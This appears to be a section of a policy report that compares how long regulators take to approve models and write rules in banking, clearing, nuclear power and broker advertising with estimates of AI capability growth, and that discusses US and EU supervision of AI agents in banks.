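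Since 1 October 2026, the ECB (2026) has let banks use a materially changed credit-risk model shortly after submitting a complete application, and it now assesses the change afterwards instead of beforehand. The bank's internal control function must first credibly confirm that the revised model complies with the rules and that the bank is ready to use it. This internal sign-off largely determines when the bank can start using the model, so a careless one could do more harm than before.

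A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and uses a model to calculate *margin*, the deposit it collects to cover its losses if one of them defaults. In the United States, a clearing house that regulators consider important to the whole financial system must give its regulator 60 days' notice of a change that could materially affect its risks. It can go ahead if the regulator does not object in that time. The regulator can take another 60 days to review a novel or complex change, and the first 60 days start again when the clearing house supplies further information the regulator requested.

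Two changes at the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation show how much approval times can vary. In November 2016 it asked to replace its margin model for mortgage-backed securities, and the SEC cleared the change about two months later. The model did not respond well enough when markets became turbulent in March 2020. That November the corporation proposed a minimum margin to correct the weakness. The SEC took about seven months to approve this change, longer than the first, even though the weakness was already known. A margin change may also need approval as a change to the clearing house's rules, and that procedure can last 240 days from publication.

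A US executive order of May 2025 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set deadlines for its final decisions on reactor applications: 18 months for building and operating a new reactor, and 12 months for continuing to run an existing one. The NRC may pause these deadlines only for a failure by the applicant. The order gave the NRC until November 2026 to add the deadlines to its regulations, so a developer should check the current text before relying on them.

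Earlier reviews often took longer. Kairos Power applied in autumn 2021 to build a small test reactor in Tennessee and received its permit in December 2023, after about 26 months. In July 2023 it applied to build two similar reactors, and it received that permit after 16 months. The NRC could reuse much of its first review, which suggests a developer can save time by changing as little as possible between applications. Both permits covered construction only, so Kairos would still need permission to operate the reactors.

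A developer can also submit a calculation method to the NRC separately, then use the approved method in several applications. This is useful for a new type of model, because a dispute about the model need not delay the rest of an application. However, an 18-month limit creates a risk that the regulator will run out of time and refuse an application it might have approved after another round of questions.

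FINRA reviews advertising much faster than it did in 2023. Its staff took an average of 40 business days to review a communication filed before use in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 17 in 2025. For communications filed after use, the average fell from 38 business days to 25 and then 15. FINRA does not explain the improvement, which happened without any change in the filing rule. It says it is exploring how AI could make its reviews more efficient, and it now lets firms upload a corrected version without paying a second fee.

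A firm that must file an advertisement before using it has to file at least ten business days ahead, and it can't publish until it has made any changes FINRA specifies. FINRA doesn't have to respond within those ten days. A firm that may file after use has up to ten business days to do so, and FINRA takes another 15 on average to send its review letter. A misleading advertisement could therefore run for five weeks before the letter arrives.

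| Approval | Formal limit | Time in practice | What stops or restarts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's capital model (EU) | Six months from a complete application | Several years for some first models, including preparation | Missing documents; a pause while the insurer adjusts the model |
| Change to a bank's credit-risk model (EU, before October 2026) | Six months for a joint decision on a cross-border group | 12 to 18 months or more, on one consultancy's estimate | The period starts only with a complete application |
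| Clearing-house model change (US) | 60 days, plus 60 if novel or complex; longer if it is also a rule change | About two months and about seven months in two cases | A request for information restarts the first 60 days |
| New reactor (US) | 18 months under the 2025 order | 26 and 16 months for two construction permits before the order | Only a failure by the applicant |
| Advertisement filed with FINRA before use (US) | None for FINRA | 17 business days on average in 2025 | Changes that FINRA requires |

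### When a changed model needs approval again

An insurer needs its supervisor's approval for a *major change* to an approved model, and each insurer has a policy that defines which changes are major. The supervisor also approves this policy, so an insurer can't avoid scrutiny by rewriting the definition. Adding a new risk or a new part of the business to the model also needs approval.

Small changes can add up to a major one. The PRA treats an accumulation of minor changes as a reason for a new application, and reviews reports of model changes that insurers send at least every quarter. Suppose an insurer's policy counts a 5% change in its capital requirement as major, and the insurer makes four changes that each reduce the requirement by 1.5%:

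1 − 0.985⁴ = 5.9%

The fourth change takes the total past the threshold. But if one change raises the requirement by 4% and the next lowers it by 4%, the net effect is close to zero, even though the model now works quite differently. A good policy would add up the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction.

Under a 2014 EU regulation, a change to a bank's credit-risk model was material if it reduced the bank's total *risk-weighted assets* (its loans and other assets, adjusted for their riskiness) by at least 1.5%, or those covered by the model by at least 15%. Some changes of method were also material, whatever their effect.

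Suppose a bank has €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, of which a mortgage model covers €16 billion. If a new version of the model reduces the €16 billion by €2.5 billion, the bank's total falls by only 1.25%, but the mortgage figure falls by 15.6%, so the change is material. An increase of the same size would not cross either threshold, because supervisors worry more about a bank holding too little capital than too much.

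Thiele reports that in March 2026 the European Banking Authority, which drafts detailed EU banking rules, published revised criteria for material changes because too many routine updates met the old ones. A bank should check which version applied on the day it classified a change.

None of these procedures suits a model that retrains itself every week. An insurer could ask its supervisor to accept a model change policy that treats retraining within set limits as a minor change. If the supervisor refuses, the insurer has to freeze the model between approvals.

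### How long rules take to change

The table measures five changes from an event, law or earlier document to the date on which the new requirements applied or will apply.

| Subject | Starting point | Proposal | Adoption | Application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithms (EU) | Flash crash, May 2010 | October 2011 | Law in May 2014, detailed rules in July 2016 | January 2018 | 7 years 8 months |
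| Automated property valuations (US) | Statute, July 2010 | June 2023 | Summer 2024 | October 2025 | 15 years 2 months |
| Guidance on bank models (US) | Earlier guidance, April 2011 | Not required for guidance | April 2026 | On publication | 15 years |
| High-risk AI (EU AI Act) | Policy paper, February 2020 | April 2021 | June 2024 | Planned for August 2026, now December 2027 for credit, insurance and energy uses | 7 years 9 months, if the EU doesn't postpone it again |
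| Generative AI in brokers' communications (US) | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | July 2026 | None yet | None yet | Over 4 years so far |

The totals aren't strictly comparable because the starting points differ. Lenders were using automated valuations well before Congress legislated in 2010, so that delay would be longer if counted from their first widespread use. The bank guidance was in use throughout its 15 years, while American lenders had no specific federal rule on the quality of automated valuations until 2025.

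Six agencies took nearly 13 years to propose the valuation rule, then another two years and four months to adopt it and put it into effect. Congress had required them to write it together but set no deadline, and they had hundreds of other rules to write after the financial crisis.

The EU's delay in regulating trading algorithms was spread more evenly across the stages. The European Commission took 17 months to propose a law, and Parliament and the national governments took another 31 to agree on it. Officials then spent 26 months on the detailed rules, including RTS 6, and firms had nearly 18 months to prepare. The law was due to apply from January 2017, but the EU postponed it by a year because regulators and firms could not build the necessary data systems in time.

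Some of this time is useful. Public comments can reveal that a requirement is impossible to meet, and firms need time to build controls and train the people who will sign. The slowest stage in making the valuation rule brought no such benefit, because nobody outside the agencies had a draft to comment on.

### How this compares with measured AI capability

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated doubling times closer to four months.

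If the length doubles every four months, a two-year rulemaking covers:

24 ÷ 4 = 6 doublings, and 2⁶ = 64

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow from one hour when a regulator proposes a rule to 64 hours, or about eight working days, when the rule takes effect. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would reach only about 11 hours. The estimate depends heavily on the doubling time, and either rate could change. There is good reason not to extend the trend over the 92 months the EU took to regulate trading algorithms, since a four-month doubling time would multiply the task length by more than eight million.

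A factor of 64 in software tasks over two years does not mean that financial or engineering analysis improves by the same factor. A programmer can often check code within minutes by running tests, and the same tests help developers train the model. Nobody can fully check a January gas forecast until February, and an unexpected storm can make even a sound forecast wrong.

A software task usually comes with most of the files needed to finish it, while a model drafting an oil-spill plan has no information about a crack in the wall around the tank unless somebody has inspected the wall. In METR's 2025 results, one leading model succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour, which is far too low a rate for work that someone has to sign. It reached 80% only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

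Tests in finance give a more direct measure. In the Finance Agent benchmark, from the testing company Vals AI, models use company filings to answer questions that a junior financial analyst might face. When it appeared in 2025, the best model answered 46.8% correctly. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, and later models may well have done better.

The share of wrong answers fell by about a quarter in roughly ten months, from 53.2% to 39.3%. At a four-month doubling time, the length of software tasks would have grown almost sixfold over the same period. The two measures can't be converted, since a test score can't exceed 100%. But a research analyst who relied on the software trend might have expected a nearly reliable assistant, when it would still have answered about two in five questions wrong.

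The public evidence for engineering is thinner. Tests that use problems with one known answer leave out much of the work an engineer seals, such as choosing which cases to calculate. In the solar farm study, the power-flow program calculated the summer afternoon correctly, but the AI system should have tested the spring Sunday. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2026 exercise on AI monitoring produced no test scores. An engineering firm that wants to know how fast AI is improving at its own work should keep a set of old studies with known mistakes and try each new model on them.

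### What determines the timetable

In April 2026 the US banking agencies updated their guidance on conventional models, which had changed comparatively slowly, and left out generative and agentic AI because it was changing quickly. This doesn't fit the pattern expected if capability determined when rules arrive, with the newest systems getting rules first and rules arriving faster as AI improved.

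The 2010 flash crash allows a closer comparison, because American and European regulators were responding to the same kind of technology. The SEC proposed its market access rule in January 2010, before the crash, and adopted it in November, six months after the crash. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011, six and a half years before the EU's rules applied. The EU's rules covered far more, and the SEC already had a draft that it could adopt by a vote of five commissioners.

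Incidents can therefore speed up a rule, especially when a draft already exists, and the same seems true in energy. In July 2024 a grid fault in northern Virginia caused data centres to drop about 1,500 MW of demand almost simultaneously. Two years later FERC ordered standards for such loads, and NERC submitted its proposal within about four months because the order set a deadline.

But an incident doesn't always lead to a rule. After Knight's loss in 2012, the US futures regulator proposed testing requirements for algorithmic traders, then withdrew the proposal under new leadership in 2020. The valuation rule, by contrast, advanced after the Biden administration made bias in home appraisals a priority, and the final text included a requirement on discrimination that the statute did not spell out.

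Politics can also produce very fast results. On 2 October 2026, an executive order told US agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining banks' use of generative and agentic AI that used the new term and cited the order. OCC staff may have started work on the framework before the order, but the 33 days between the two is short compared with the times in the table.

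The EU also postponed its AI Act quickly. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later, in July 2026. The original law took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Lawmakers were under pressure from companies that wanted lighter rules, but they also acted because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

Staffing and procedure seem to matter most to how long decisions on individual models take. Without needing a better understanding of AI, FINRA more than halved its review time under an unchanged rule, and the ECB sped up model changes by moving its assessment to a later stage.

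These cases are too few and too different to show how much each cause contributes, but they suggest that better technology affects rules indirectly. AI let brokers produce communications faster than principals could approve them, and brokers complained. FINRA was already reviewing its rules at the time, and that review determined when it acted on the problem.

Supervisors can respond more quickly by asking questions. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026 that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and to say whether they had "kill switches". Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October, US regulators were asking how banks monitor and approve the actions of AI agents and whether people remain involved in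 key decisions. That report followed several incidents involving AI agents.

Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but the questions are plausible and a bank could prepare answers now. The drawback of supervising this way is that a bank may not learn what its examiner considers acceptable until the examination, and two banks with different examiners may get different answers.

### Leaving systems out, postponing duties or relaxing approval

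Regulators who can't keep up with a technology have responded in three ways. Some leave it out of the rules for now, as the US banking agencies did in April. Some postpone duties already in law, as the EU did. Others relax approval and check more afterwards, as the ECB has done and FINRA proposes to do.

Leaving new systems out of the guidance avoids tests that would soon be obsolete. But a bank could then escape the guidance by replacing a conventional model with a language model, which gives banks a reason to switch. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach from the agencies on agentic AI.

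The OCC's November framework came six and a half months after the April guidance and fills part of the gap. It tells examiners to consider the consequences of a failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that the document creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, and that it is for examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks. Banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, may find it useful, but their examiners need not follow it.

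The OCC calls the framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly. This suits technology that changes every few months and is much faster than making a rule. It also makes old approvals harder to judge, because the text on the OCC's website may differ from the version in use when a bank approved its system. Whoever signs the approval should save a dated copy of the framework with it.

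A footnote in the framework discloses that the OCC prepared the document with the help of AI and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved it. The footnote doesn't name the person. That disclosure would not be enough for an advertisement at a brokerage firm, because the firm must record the name of the principal who approved the advertisement.

Postponing duties keeps the requirements intact and gives firms a date to work towards. But even if every bank and insurer uses the 16-month delay to the AI Act to train its overseers, the systems firms deploy in December 2027 may work quite differently from those the overseers trained on. At a four-month doubling time, the length of software tasks AI can complete would double four times during the delay.

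Relaxing approval works best when mistakes are easy to find and reverse. Suppose a bank adopts a faulty credit-risk model that lowers its risk-weighted assets by €2 billion. If the bank must hold capital equal to 10% of those assets, it will hold €200 million too little capital until the ECB finds the fault. The ECB can then order the bank to make up the shortfall, and usually nobody will have lost money. But if the bank fails first, it will have €200 million less capital to absorb its losses.

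A misleading advertisement is harder to reverse, because customers may already have bought the product. FINRA accepts that its plan to let firms file fund rankings after use could leave investors acting on false information for a time. It considers the risk low because about 13% of those filings failed its review, compared with 24% of all communications filed before use. But 13% isn't obviously low, and new firms account for most of the failures in the 24% figure.

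Relaxing approval seems the most defensible of the three responses when the regulator does check afterwards and the firm's own sign-off is strong. A regulator that cuts both the early and later checks has reduced supervision. Leaving systems out is reasonable for a few months, but it needs an end date, and the April guidance set none.

### Has the US request for information on bank AI appeared?

In April the US banking agencies said they planned to ask the public for information on how banks use AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that the OCC promised in its spring risk report that the request would come in the "near future".

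The request does not seem to have appeared. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), the agency's list of its announcements for the year, contains no such request up to 13 November, nearly seven months after the April guidance. The list is not conclusive, because it skips one number after that guidance, 2026-14, and the agencies could have published the request since 13 November. A search of the Federal Register, where US agencies publish formal requests for comment, could show whether they have.

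The joint request on model risk and AI that the three agencies promised is easy to confuse with two other documents. In September the OCC asked for comments on proposed guidance about banks' outside suppliers, and in November it extended the deadline. The FDIC has asked how it should examine banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC mentions agentic AI in that request and asks how examiners can tell unsafe use of new technology from a well-controlled experiment.

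Goodwin takes the promise as a sign that formal guidance is coming. That may be right, but a similar request in March 2021 led to little. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reports that federal agencies asked banks how they used and controlled AI and whether they needed clearer rules. Five years later, the agencies revised their guidance on models but left out the newest kinds of AI.

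Even if the new request appeared in January 2027 and allowed 60 days for comments, as the 2021 request did at first, the agencies would still have to read the answers, agree on a text and publish it. A bank that wants to use an AI agent next year should therefore write its own approval policy now, specifying who may authorise the agent, which actions need a person's approval and which changes require a new authorisation. If federal guidance arrives later, the bank can check its policy and the agents it has already approved against that guidance.
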